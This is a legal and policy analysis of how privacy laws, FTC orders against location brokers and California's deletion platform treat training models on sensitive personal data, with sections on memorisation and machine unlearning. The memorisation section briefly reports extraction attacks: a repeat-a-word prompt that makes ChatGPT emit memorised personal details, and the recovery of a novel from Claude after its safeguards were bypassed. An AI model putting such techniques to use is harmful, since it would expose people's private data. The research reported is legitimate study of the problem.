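Privacy laws restrict particular acts, such as selling data or processing it without consent. A broker barred from selling records of clinic visits might still train a model on them and sell the model's predictions. Whether that is legal depends largely on how the law defines terms such as "sell" and "process".

### Sale, sharing, processing, secondary use and consent

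In most states with privacy laws, selling personal data means giving it to a third party in exchange for money or "other valuable consideration", which Future of Privacy Forum's *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)* calls a broad definition. Virginia counts only exchanges for money. Under either definition, a broker that trains a model on its own servers has not sold the training data, because nobody else has received it.

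Sharing also requires a recipient, but not payment. In California, "sharing" means only disclosure for targeted advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses. In Washington's health data act, it covers almost any disclosure to another company.

Processing covers nearly everything a company can do with data, including storing, analysing and deleting it. Training a model on data therefore counts as processing. If a law requires consent to process sensitive data, a company needs consent to train on that data unless an exemption applies.

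Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. California's privacy act limits a business's use of data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the original purpose, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which the data was collected. A woman who shares her location with a weather app to get a forecast does not expect the data to train a model that predicts who wants fertility treatment. California's regulations judge the purpose by what the consumer would reasonably expect, and few people expect anything from a broker they have never heard of. This would weaken a broker's argument that it bought the data to develop products and said so in its privacy notice.

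Consent is valid only if the person knows what she is agreeing to. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which settles the Kochava case, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. The company must first explain what it will collect and why, separately from its privacy policy. Closing a pop-up doesn't count as consent, and neither does agreement obtained through a manipulative design. If a screen mentions only local offers, a tap on "allow" is poor evidence that the person agreed to have her data used to train a model.

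Suppose a broker has records of 50,000 phones seen at fertility clinics. It trains a lookalike model on them, scores two million other phones and sells a list of the 100,000 highest scorers. The clinic records never leave the company, and the list contains no coordinates, so a ban on selling precise geolocation would probably not apply. A rule on processing would apply both when the broker trains the model and when it scores the two million phones. Even if all 50,000 owners had consented to the training, their consent would not cover the people the model scores.

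### The X-Mode and Kochava orders

The FTC's settlements with two location brokers differ on the use of data about visits to sensitive locations. The *Decision and Order* against X-Mode Social, published for comment in January 2024 and later made final, forbids the company to sell, disclose or "otherwise use" such data. The Kochava order omits the words "otherwise use".

| | X-Mode order | Kochava order |
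|---|---|---|
| Acts forbidden for sensitive location data | Sale, disclosure and other use | Sale and disclosure |
| Places covered by both | Medical facilities, religious organisations, schools and childcare, shelters and services for homeless people and survivors of domestic violence | The same |
| Places covered by only one | Prisons, union offices, associations serving racial or ethnic groups, services for refugees and immigrants | Military and federal law enforcement sites |
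| Review of the list of places | Every six months | Every three months |
| Limit on keeping personal data | As long as reasonably necessary for the original purpose, and never indefinitely | A published deletion timeframe, with an express bar on indefinite retention only for new types of data |
| Length of the order | At least 20 years | 10 years |

Both lists of protected places include schools. The Kochava definition quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation commentary covers places that provide education or childcare to minors, although the commentary states that the order dropped them. White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data* also lists schools and childcare providers among the protected places. The commentary is right that the Kochava order covers fewer kinds of place overall.

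X-Mode must also take steps to stop its customers from using its data to work out where someone lives, or to link people to protests or LGBTQ+ venues. The Kochava order has no equivalent provision. A Kochava customer could therefore use location data to find a person's home without breaking the order, provided the data does not involve a sensitive location.

### Whether either broker could train a model

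The order appears to bar X-Mode from training a model on clinic visits, because that is a use of sensitive location data. However, X-Mode could argue that training falls under the order's exception for converting such data into something other than location data, since a model's parameters are not coordinates.

That argument is weaker for a model than for a label attached to a person. Elsewhere, the order refers to "any model, algorithm or derived data", which suggests that the FTC distinguished models from data, so an exception for turning data into other data may not cover turning it into a model.

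In its *Comments in response to the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Consent Order* (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to remove the exception. It argued that a record of a visit to a Planned Parenthood clinic is private even without the clinic's address. Under the exception, X-Mode could replace the GPS coordinate with a ZIP code, and the order would no longer restrict the resulting data.

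Kochava doesn't need such an exception, because its order has no general ban on use. It could train a model on clinic visits and sell the scores, as long as neither the model nor the scores disclosed the visits. But other parts of the order limit which visits it could use. Kochava's subsidiary Collective Data Solutions, which took over the brokerage business during the lawsuit, must check whether people consented to the collection and use of location data it gets from suppliers, and stop using any data for which it cannot confirm consent. If someone withdraws consent, it has 30 days to stop using the location data from that person's device. The same rules apply to Kochava if it returns to the business.

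The gap in the Kochava order is narrower than its title suggests, but it still matters. The broker may confirm either that people's consent met the full definition, which requires a clear statement of the purpose, or that they "specifically consent" to the collection, use and disclosure of their data. The order does not specify whether "use" in the second test has to include training, so a supplier's screen that asks permission to use location "for analytics" might satisfy it.

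X-Mode's order excludes data collected outside the United States and used for security. CDT called that exclusion unclear, because brokers buy from one another and often can't tell where data came from. Kochava's order excludes location data used for security wherever the company collected it, and its definition of security includes detecting fraud. The ban on disclosing sensitive location data might therefore not cover records that Kochava supplied to train a fraud-detection model. The duty to confirm consent would still cover them, because the definition of supplier data has no security exclusion.

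How long a broker keeps its data also affects training, because the broker can reuse old records whenever it builds a new model. X-Mode must delete personal data once it no longer reasonably needs the data for the original purpose. Collective Data Solutions must publish its purposes, its business needs and a deletion timeframe, but the order sets no maximum, so a timeframe of 15 years might comply. The Yale Journal commentary identifies this weakness but does not mention a separate clause requiring a timeframe that "precludes indefinite retention" for any new type of data the company begins to collect.

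When the FTC announced the settlement, it said that orders like Kochava's have the force of law once a judge approves and signs them. The federal court in Idaho docketed the order on June 25 as Document 138, which is good evidence that the judge has entered it. If so, many of its 90-day deadlines passed on September 23, including the one for de-identifying older location data, or making it non-sensitive, where Kochava cannot show consent.

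Other brokers may read the two orders as a sign of what the FTC considers unfair, but must look to state law for more specific rules.

### Duties to disclose training

Connecticut has one of the few state privacy rules that mention language models. Governor Ned Lamont signed Public Act 25-113 on June 25, 2025 (BCLP, *Connecticut Quietly Adds AI Disclosure Mandate to Consumer Privacy Law*, 2025). Covington's *Connecticut Legislature Amends Its Privacy Statute* (2025) says the act requires a company's privacy notice to disclose whether the company "collects, uses, or sells personal data for the purpose of training large language models". The amendments took effect on July 1, 2026, and cover companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 Connecticut consumers (CBIA, *Connecticut Legislative AI, Data Privacy Updates*). They also cover any company that offers personal data for sale (Future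 of Privacy Forum), so they should apply to most brokers with data on Connecticut residents.

Readers learn little about the data from the notice. A company can answer without naming its suppliers or distinguishing clinic visits from shopping histories. Lookalike models, propensity scores and movement models such as SeMoFlow are not large language models, so a broker could train all three and truthfully answer no. It is also unclear whether the seller's or the buyer's purpose counts in a sale. A broker that sells forum posts to an AI developer without asking how they will be used may claim that it did not sell them "for the purpose of" training.

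A Vermont privacy law that takes effect on January 1, 2028 will require a similar notice. The state's separate data broker law will also require brokers to disclose whether they share data with generative AI developers, according to Venable.

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed any of them, and whether they contain personal information. The law applies to systems released or substantially modified since 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems.

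If a chatbot company trained its model on a broker's location trails, AB 2013 would require it to disclose that the training data was purchased or licensed and included personal information, but the public might not learn that this information was about clinic visits. The law covers only systems that generate synthetic content such as text or images, so it excludes a lookalike model that ranks customers. A public tool that generates realistic itineraries might be covered.

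### California's risk assessments

California's privacy regulations, also in force since January 2026, require a business to assess certain risky activities before starting them. These include selling personal information, processing sensitive data, and using automated processing to infer someone's health, interests or behaviour from their presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic, a school or a place of worship.

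A business must also do an assessment if it intends to use personal information to train technology for making significant decisions about people, such as decisions on loans, housing or jobs. The same applies to training facial recognition, emotion recognition and some other identification systems. Advertising doesn't count as a significant decision, so training a marketing lookalike model would not by itself require an assessment under this rule. The broker in the fertility example would probably need one anyway, because it processes sensitive data and draws conclusions from clinic visits.

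In the assessment, the business itself weighs the benefits of processing against the risks to privacy, rather than applying to the state for a licence. The stated goal is to restrict or stop processing when the risks outweigh the benefits. Businesses have until December 31, 2027 to assess activities that began before 2026 and are still going on. They do not have to publish the assessments, so the rules may change what brokers do without the public learning much about it.

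### New Jersey's lapsed proposal

In June 2025, New Jersey's Division of Consumer Affairs proposed regulations that would have directly limited training by narrowing the internal research exemption in the state's privacy act. A company could not have relied on the exemption if it used the data to train AI, unless the person affirmatively consented. Sharing the data or the resulting research with a third party would also have ruled out the exemption, with exceptions such as de-identified data (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025).

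The proposal did not define AI. Troutman Pepper Locke warned that the term might cover everything from ordinary machine learning to generative systems, including tools built only for internal use. A retailer might have needed consent to use customers' purchase histories to train a model that forecast how many coats to stock. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025) asked the state to let companies train AI models on personal data without affirmative consent.

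The proposed regulations expired on June 2, 2026, because the division had not adopted them within a year. The proposal had drawn about 50 comments, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New Jersey's Proposed Data Privacy Regulations Have Expired* (2026), and industry critics had objected to the AI restriction among other provisions. The division must publish any new version and take comments again. For now, New Jersey bans the sale of sensitive data but has no regulation requiring consent to use the research exemption for AI training.

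### Exemptions for research and product improvement

Virginia's privacy act allows companies to use personal data to "conduct internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology". Many states that based their privacy laws on Virginia's have similar wording. A broker could describe almost any model as a new or improved product, so the exemption might allow training that would otherwise require consent.

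There are two good arguments against that reading. Research is no longer purely internal once the broker sells the model's scores. Virginia also requires exempt processing to be necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and a broker would struggle to show that it needed identifiable clinic-visit data to improve a general advertising product. The former officials writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation urge lawmakers to re-examine exemptions for "product improvements", which they think may serve as catch-all justifications.

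California gives its own version of the exemption to service providers, companies that handle data on another business's behalf. In an example from its regulations, an email marketing firm may study how a client's customers respond to messages and use what it learns to improve the service it offers everyone, but it may not use the client's mailing list to send another client's emails. An AI company could argue that a model trained on one client's data may likewise be used for other clients, as long as the model does not reveal that data.

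The case for such exemptions is that companies need real data to fix faults and test their products. Asking for consent again each time would be tedious for users and nearly impossible for a broker that has no contact with them. A consent rule for training would therefore be close to a ban for brokers, while a large platform could ask its users for consent on another screen.

### Maryland's limit on use

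Maryland law allows sensitive data to be processed, including for training, only when this is strictly necessary to provide a product or service the person requested. Consent does not replace this requirement. A broker's marketing model will rarely meet it, because the people in its data have not requested anything from the broker.

An app that people use directly has a better case for training on their data than a data broker does. A navigation app may need past trips to predict traffic, and it could argue that training on them is part of maintaining the service. Training a separate advertising model would be much harder to defend. Maryland also exempts some internal operations, and a company would probably test the limits of those exemptions before giving up a profitable model.

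Some newer laws restrict what companies do with a model's output. Connecticut and Maryland have prohibited businesses from using consumers' personal data to set personalised prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Leapfrog California on Privacy Law* (2026). According to Venable, Colorado will require notices from January 2027 when automated technology materially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, loans or insurance, and human review after some adverse decisions. A broker could comply with both kinds of rule and still train models on sensitive data, but its scores would be less useful to some buyers.

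### One dataset in four states

Suppose a broker has bought records of phones that spent two hours at a family planning clinic. Each record has an advertising ID, coordinates and a time. The broker has no consent from the phones' owners and no direct dealings with them, and it is large enough for every state's general privacy law to apply. In the table, "unsettled" means the wording supports more than one reasonable reading.

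| What the broker does | California | Maryland | Virginia | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Sells the records to an AI developer | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited if the records identify people; unsettled if they identify only phones | Prohibited without each person's signed authorization |
| (b) Trains a lookalike model and sells scores | Training prohibited; sale of scores unsettled | Training prohibited unless an exemption applies; sale of scores unsettled | Unsettled | Training prohibited without consent; sale of health-related scores prohibited without signed authorization |
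| (c) Trains a model and licenses it | Training prohibited; licence unsettled | Training prohibited unless an exemption applies; licence unsettled | Unsettled | Training prohibited without consent; licence unsettled |
| (d) De-identifies the records before selling or training | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably allowed if the data meets the legal test; unsettled whether the broker could lawfully obtain it | Later use allowed if the data meets the legal test; de-identifying it without consent probably prohibited |

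California's AB 45 bans the use and sale of information about people at or near family planning centres, and forbids companies to keep it. These bans probably still apply after a person leaves, since the ban on keeping the information would otherwise achieve little. But a broker might argue that the protection ends then, because the law describes a person who "is" there.

The outcome in California depends on the type of clinic. If the records came from a cancer clinic, AB 45 would not apply. The general privacy act would let the broker sell people's records until they opted out, and only weaker limits, such as the rule on compatible purposes, would apply to training. The outcome in Maryland and Washington would stay the same, because both states protect health data more broadly.

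Scores create a different problem because they may describe people who have never visited the clinic. A broker that sells a score called "likely to seek fertility treatment" is selling an inference about health, which Washington law clearly protects. If the broker calls the same score "Audience 47", it can argue that the score reveals nothing. A regulator could answer that the broker built the score to find people like clinic patients, and that this is why the buyer pays for it.

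Whether scenario (b) is legal in Virginia depends on three unsettled questions. The state's privacy act requires consent to process precise geolocation, and the first question is whether the research exemption removes that requirement. The exemption does not apply to Virginia's separate law on reproductive health information. The other two questions are whether that law binds a broker that deals only with other businesses, and whether it covers records that identify only phones.

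Virginia defines a sale narrowly, so its sale ban would not apply if a broker gave an AI developer the records in exchange for free use of the developer's model. The broker would still need consent under the privacy act, because handing over the records is processing.

Washington's health data act applies more clearly to training because it defines "collect" to include "otherwise process". Its consent rule for collection therefore covers training too, and it has no general exemption for internal product research.

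A broker that licenses a model to a customer transfers parameters rather than rows of data. Whether this counts as a sale of personal data depends on what the model can reproduce. California's definition of personal information covers AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". That might include a movement model that had memorised one woman's trips, in which case the broker licensing it would be selling her information. It would not include a simple lookalike model that stores a weight for age and another for neighbourhood.

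Removing identifiers from months of detailed location trails will not usually exempt the data from these rules, because it will still fail the legal test for de-identification. The broker also has to hold and process identifiable records while it removes the identifiers, and in Washington that alone requires consent. California's AB 45 and Maryland's strict necessity rule raise the same difficulty. The FTC's orders are more practical and allow the two brokers to keep some old location data if they de-identify it.

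### A federal law that would replace the state rules

Congress is considering a bill that could make most of these differences irrelevant. The SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413, would bar states from making, keeping or enforcing any law that "relates to" its provisions, according to the Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency*. Courts have read the same phrase very broadly in federal laws on employee benefits and airlines. If they read it similarly here, the bill could displace the sale bans, Maryland's limit on use, and Connecticut's notice about language models. The bill's exceptions and the courts would determine how much of Washington's health data act survives.

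The bill would leave some existing federal rules in place. It exempts medical records under HIPAA, data covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, student records under FERPA, and some financial and employment data, according to Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act*.

Supporters of the SECURE Data Act want companies to follow one set of rules instead of dozens. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, considers the bill close to the law that many states already have. But EPIC told Congress in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* that the bill "sets a weaker standard than the weakest state law as the national ceiling". California's privacy agency wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and has urged Congress to reject this bill, according to Maynard Nexsen's *The SECURE Data Act*.

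A second proposal, from a bipartisan group in the House in June, is a framework that would let the federal government override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It could affect laws such as AB 2013, depending on how Congress defined a state AI law, but a ban on selling location data would be much harder to classify as one.

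Neither measure is close to replacing the state rules. Members introduced the SECURE Data Act on April 21, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists no formal action after its referral to two House committees that day. A subcommittee held a hearing on June 3 and split along party lines, according to StateScoop (2026). By late September, experts thought Congress was highly unlikely to pass a federal privacy law this year, according to Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

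## Deletion requests and trained models

In August 2026, data brokers had to start processing requests from California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which lets a resident tell every registered broker to delete her data. A broker may already have used that data to score her, put her in a segment or train a model, and a deletion request affects each of these differently.

### How DROP works

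A resident first uses the state technology department's identity system to prove that she lives in California. The system sends DROP only a pass-or-fail result, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). She then enters details such as her name, email address and phone number. She can also add her phone's advertising ID, her smart TV's identifier and her car's identification number.

DROP hashes these details immediately and does not keep the originals. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), each broker then downloads the hashed requests, puts its own records into a standard format, hashes them and looks for matches. The format matters because "Jane@example.com" and "jane@example.com" produce different hashes.

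When a broker matches a deletion request to its records, it must delete everything it holds about the person unless an exemption applies. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, this includes location and health data and any inferences drawn from them. The broker must process requests at least every 45 days. It must also delete any data it later buys about the person, who therefore needs to ask only once.

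The resident can look up what each broker reported, though results can take up to 90 days to appear. A broker can report that it deleted her record, found no record, or found one that the law allows it to keep. If her details match several people, the broker may keep the data but must stop selling or sharing it.

Deletion requests are especially hard to match to location data, because a location feed may identify phones only by advertising ID. If a woman gives DROP only her name, email address and phone number, a broker with a year of her phone's movements could truthfully report that it found no record. Adding the advertising ID solves this, but according to *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, iPhone users need a third-party app to see theirs. If she has reset the ID, the new one won't match her older records unless the broker has linked the two.

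Brokers may keep information that people gave them directly, information from public records, and data covered by federal credit-reporting law. They may also de-identify data instead of deleting it.

### Enrolment and enforcement

More than 325,000 people had signed up for the platform by July 10, 2026, and more than 550,000, or about 1.4% of Californians, by the beginning of October. By then, it covered more than 650 brokers. CalPrivacy reported that 99% of these people had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more.

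These figures come from the brokers' own status reports and don't show how much each broker deleted or how often it missed a record it should have found. Outside audits begin on January 1, 2028 and repeat every three years, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. Brokers have to give CalPrivacy the results only if it asks. For the first 17 months of deletions, the state therefore depends on brokers' reports, complaints and its own investigations.

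The fine for failing to delete data is $200 per request per day, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers*. A broker that ignored 10,000 valid requests for 30 days could owe $60 million. A broker that went unregistered for 30 days would owe $6,000, plus the agency's costs.

CalPrivacy had brought 17 enforcement actions against data brokers by November 17, according to its *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The agency describes them as part of a sweep against unregistered brokers, so they are weak evidence of whether registered brokers delete the data they should. In one case, a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late and agreed to honour DROP requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. An Iowa broker settled claims that it had failed to register and had demanded unnecessary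 information from people who wanted to opt out, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*.

### How brokers handled requests before DROP

Two studies tested how well brokers dealt with privacy requests when people had to contact each company separately. Both predate DROP deletions.

For *Consumer Beware!*, a team at the University of California, Irvine asked brokers in the state's registry what data they held on one of the researchers, a California resident. The team dropped 89 of the registry's 543 entries, including 50 duplicates, and sent requests to the other 454 between late 2024 and early 2025. Of these, 195 brokers (43%) never answered, although California law requires a reply within 45 days even from a company that holds no data on the person. Another 5% answered late.

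The true failure rate may be slightly higher. The 89 entries that the team dropped included 29 brokers that it could not properly ask, because of problems such as a dead website or an email address that rejected messages. Counting those as failures gives 224 out of 483, or 46%. The study also followed only one person's requests, and brokers might have treated someone else differently.

Only 22 brokers sent the researcher any data. Many wanted more information before they would look, including seven that asked for a full Social Security number and one that asked for a grocery store's frequent-shopper number. The researchers requested access rather than deletion because a broker can claim to have deleted someone's data without offering any proof. DROP's status reports also don't prove that a broker deleted the data.

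Brokers must post how many privacy requests of each kind they received and how they handled them. Gueorguieva and colleagues, at Stanford and the University of Washington, read the privacy policies of all 522 brokers in the 2025 registry, before the July 1 deadline and again at least 45 days after it. Only 9% of brokers met every reporting duty, and 45% reported no requests of any kind. The law sets no fine for failing to post the figures, which may partly explain the low compliance.

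The researchers then examined how 250 of these brokers take requests. They picked 50 brokers that had published no figures and 50 from each of four groups ranked by the number of requests received, then weighted the results to represent all 522. They found that 43% of brokers made it impossible to exercise all six rights under California's privacy act, and 64% had at least one feature that made requests harder. One opt-out form required eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row.

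About 88% of brokers offered a way to request deletion, so DROP's main benefit is that one form replaces hundreds. It does not handle requests to see or correct data, so people who want to know what a broker has inferred about them must still use the older procedures.

### What a deletion request reaches

Suppose a broker knows that a woman bought prenatal vitamins. The broker used her record and 99,999 others to train a model that predicts pregnancy, then scored her with it and sold a list of the people with the highest scores.

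| What the broker holds | Example | Effect of a matching DROP request |
|---|---|---|
| Source record | The date she bought the vitamins | The broker must delete it, unless an exemption applies |
| Score | A 17% chance that she is pregnant | The broker must delete it, because it is an inference about her |
| Segment | Her advertising ID on a list called "Expecting" | The broker must remove her, but can keep selling the rest of the list |
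| Model parameters | The weight the model gives to prenatal vitamins | Probably none, unless the model can output her personal information |

The request applies only to data that the broker and its contractors hold. The Delete Act does not require a broker to recall data it has already sold. A customer that is also a registered broker will receive the DROP request too, but an AI developer that keeps the data for its own use will not.

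She could write to the developer directly if she somehow learned its name. But Gueorguieva and colleagues note that the deletion right in California's general privacy act covers only data that a business collected from the person, so a developer that bought her record from a broker could refuse. DROP extends deletion to data that brokers obtained from other sources, but it does not cover the brokers' customers.

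Deleting her record may hardly change even the broker's own model. Suppose the model estimates only how common pregnancy is. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people in the training set are pregnant and the broker removes one of them, the estimate falls from 1% to 999 / 99,999, or about 0.999%. The revised model could still score her if the broker obtained new data about her, though DROP would require the broker to delete both the data and the score.

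### California's AB 1008

AB 1008, a California law in force since January 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist in physical formats such as paper, digital formats such as video files, and "abstract digital formats", which include compressed files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A company can therefore no longer argue that data stops being personal just because it is inside a model. The Delete Act uses the same definition of personal information, so a deletion request could in principle apply to a broker's model.

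The word "capable" is ambiguous. The law clearly covers a model that prints a woman's home address in response to an ordinary request, but it is less clear whether it covers one that does so only after a week of attacks by an expert. A very literal reading would also cover every model that scores people on how likely they are to be pregnant, because the score is itself personal information. The more natural reading is that the law covers information the model retained from training, not a score it calculates from purchases someone has just typed in.

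AB 1008 also does not specify how a company should delete personal information from a model. A regulator might require the company to retrain the model without the person's data, or accept a filter that blocks her name. A filter is much cheaper, but it leaves the information in the parameters, where anyone with a copy of the model may be able to extract it.

European regulators have disagreed about whether trained models contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data, because they keep only statistical relationships between fragments of words. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, took the view that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of getting that data out of it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. Under the Board's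 standard, the answer depends on testing each model.

### What models reproduce from their training data

Researchers have repeatedly got language models to output passages from their training data. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and inspected the 1,800 that seemed most likely to contain memorised text. They found 604 memorised passages, one of which contained a person's name, email address, phone number and street address.

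Safety training did not stop later models from reproducing their training data. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it sometimes began to output training data instead. They extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported that they had extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. The same approach recovered only about 4% of the book from GPT-4.1.

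Language models memorise text more easily when it appears many times in their training data, as a famous novel does. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, language models generated it about a thousand times as often as a passage that appeared once. If models trained on location trails behave the same way, they are more likely to reproduce a phone's nightly return home than a single visit to a clinic. But these experiments tested text, so they do not show how often a location model reproduces a real person's movements.

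Most marketing models can memorise much less. A logistic regression with 50 inputs has only 51 parameters, too few to hold the purchase histories of 100,000 people. Some lookalike models are an exception because they use nearest neighbours, a common method that compares each new person with the members of the seed audience and therefore keeps the members' records in the model. Deleting a record from such a model is simple because each record is stored separately.

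### What machine unlearning can and cannot do

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if a particular record had never been in the training data. The surest method is to delete the record and retrain the model from scratch. A broker could do this every 45 days for a logistic regression, since training one on data from 100,000 people usually takes seconds or minutes. Retraining a large language model could take months and cost many millions of dollars.

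One way to reduce the cost is to divide the training data into separate parts, or shards, and train a small model on each. The system combines the small models' answers, and a deletion requires the company to retrain only the model that used the deleted record. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described this method in 2021. It works well for occasional deletions but badly for large batches. If deletions fall at random across *S* shards, then *k* deletions affect on average

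*S* × [1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*]

of them. With 100 shards, 10 deletions affect about 10 shards, but 500 deletions affect about 99. DROP had more than 550,000 users by October, so a large broker would probably have to retrain nearly everything.

For a simple model, a company can instead calculate roughly how the parameters would have come out without the record. In a logistic regression with weights *β*, the new weights are approximately

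*β*′ = *β* + *H*⁻¹(*p* − *y*)*x*.

Here *x* is the list of facts about the person whose record is being deleted, *y* is her label, and *p* is the model's estimate of the probability that she was pregnant. *H* is a matrix that describes how strongly the remaining records constrain the weights. If she was pregnant (*y* = 1) and the model estimated a 17% chance, then *p* − *y* is −0.83, and the correction weakens the link between her purchases and pregnancy. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2020 how to add noise during training so that an observer could hardly distinguish the corrected model from a retrained one.

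The formula needs *x* and *y*, so the broker has to correct the model before it deletes her record. If it deletes the record first, it can't use this method and would have to retrain the model.

Large language models have no comparably reliable shortcut. Developers can train a model further to make it worse at predicting the text it should forget, but this can damage its other abilities or merely hide the text. Pratyush Maini and colleagues tested several such methods in 2024, using biographies of 200 invented authors so that they knew exactly what a model had learned and from where. None of the methods made the model behave like one that had never been trained on the biographies.

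The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues also found that compressing a model can restore much of what unlearning removed. Companies often compress models by storing their parameters less precisely, so that they run on cheaper hardware. The unlearned models in the tests retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but compressing them to four bits per parameter raised this to 83%. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding them largely reversed its effect.

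Unlearning also can't remove patterns that a model would have learned from other people's data. Someone who asks a broker to delete her data may hope that companies will stop guessing whether she is pregnant, but unlearning does not achieve that.

### FTC orders to delete derived products

The FTC has avoided these technical difficulties by requiring some companies to destroy whole models. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which harvested Facebook users' data, required the political consultancy to destroy algorithms and equations that originated from that data. In 2021, the FTC ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models trained on its users' pictures.

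A 2022 settlement applied the same remedy to children's data. The FTC alleged that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had used a weight-loss app to collect data from children as young as eight without proper parental consent. The companies had to pay $1.5 million and delete the data and any models or algorithms they had built with it.

The orders against location brokers define derived products broadly. X-Mode's order covers "any model, algorithm or derived data" that the company developed, in whole or in part, from its old location data. Both audience segments and trained models fit that wording. Gravy Analytics must also delete its historic location data and the products it developed from that data. The FTC also required Gravy to tell recent customers to delete the data, de-identify it or make it non-sensitive.

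An exception in X-Mode's order lets the company keep old data and products if it obtains people's consent, de-identifies the data or makes it non-sensitive. A broker might argue that a model's parameters are already de-identified, but this should fail if the model can reproduce someone's location trail.

These orders are much stronger than an individual's deletion request. The FTC does not have to prove that a model memorised anyone's data, because the orders aim to stop a company from profiting from data it should not have had. The words "in whole or in part" mean that a company can't keep a model by showing that most of its training data was lawful.

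But the remedy depends on the FTC bringing a case, and each order binds only the company it names and those acting with it. A developer that had already trained a model on X-Mode's data would not have to delete the model under that order. The wording also does not prove that X-Mode had trained a model, since the definition covers ordinary segments too.

### The free speech objection

Data brokers argue that some deletion laws violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. They rely heavily on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision about pharmacy records. Pharmacies in Vermont sold records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, without patients' names. Data companies turned these records into reports that helped drug makers' sales staff decide how to approach each doctor. A Vermont law barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug makers from using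 them that way, unless the doctor consented.

The Court struck down the law by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech", and saw a strong argument for treating the prescription records as speech too. The Court did not have to settle that point. The law singled out one purpose, marketing, and one group of speakers, drug makers, and that was enough to require closer scrutiny than courts give to ordinary business regulation.

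Vermont said it was protecting doctors' privacy, but the law let pharmacies share the same records with researchers, insurers and others. The Court suggested that a broader privacy law that allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified cases would have presented a different question. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, regarded the law as ordinary economic regulation with only a small effect on speech.

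Both sides can therefore cite *Sorrell*. DROP requires deletion whatever the buyer plans to do with the data, so it doesn't single out marketing as Vermont's law did. But it applies only to data brokers and has many exemptions, so a broker could argue that California, like Vermont, has chosen which speakers to burden.

The issue is more pressing under Connecticut's law because it covers public information that DROP exempts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* explains that the state's deletion right used to cover only personal data that a company got from or about a consumer. The 2026 amendments extended it to publicly available information that a company combines into a profile and offers on a public website, free or for a fee, as people-search sites do.

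In September 2026, Spokeo and other people-search companies sued Connecticut's attorney general in federal court. They argue that the state's privacy law singles out companies that publish public information and imposes "draconian penalties" for speech, according to Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech*. Their strongest point is that anyone may look up a property deed or a court record, and a newspaper may print it. It is hard to explain why the same facts should lose protection when a website puts them on one page.

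A common argument is that putting public records on one page changes what people can do with them. A stalker who would otherwise have to search several county offices for an address can buy it in a minute. *You Have the Right to Be Deleted* (Cinnamon, 2025), a law review article on First Amendment challenges to deletion laws, describes how brokers' files can fuel fraud, harassment and stalking.

Public coverage of the suit mentions no response in court from the state and no ruling. Attorney General William Tong has defended the new laws in general terms. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), a September 16 notice, lists the expanded deletion right among several protections taking effect on October 1 and argues that states must act because the federal government will not. It does not discuss the First Amendment.

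Connecticut could borrow arguments from a dispute over Daniel's Law, a New Jersey statute that lets judges, police officers and some other officials demand that companies stop publishing their home addresses. In *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC* (2025), a brief to the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, the advocacy group EPIC argues that *Sorrell* requires First Amendment scrutiny only when a law discriminates by viewpoint. It adds that courts apply at most intermediate scrutiny to limits on the commercial disclosure of personal information. Intermediate scrutiny requires a state to show that a law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The first argument reads *Sorrell* narrowly, since the Supreme Court also objected that Vermont's law singled out particular content and speakers.

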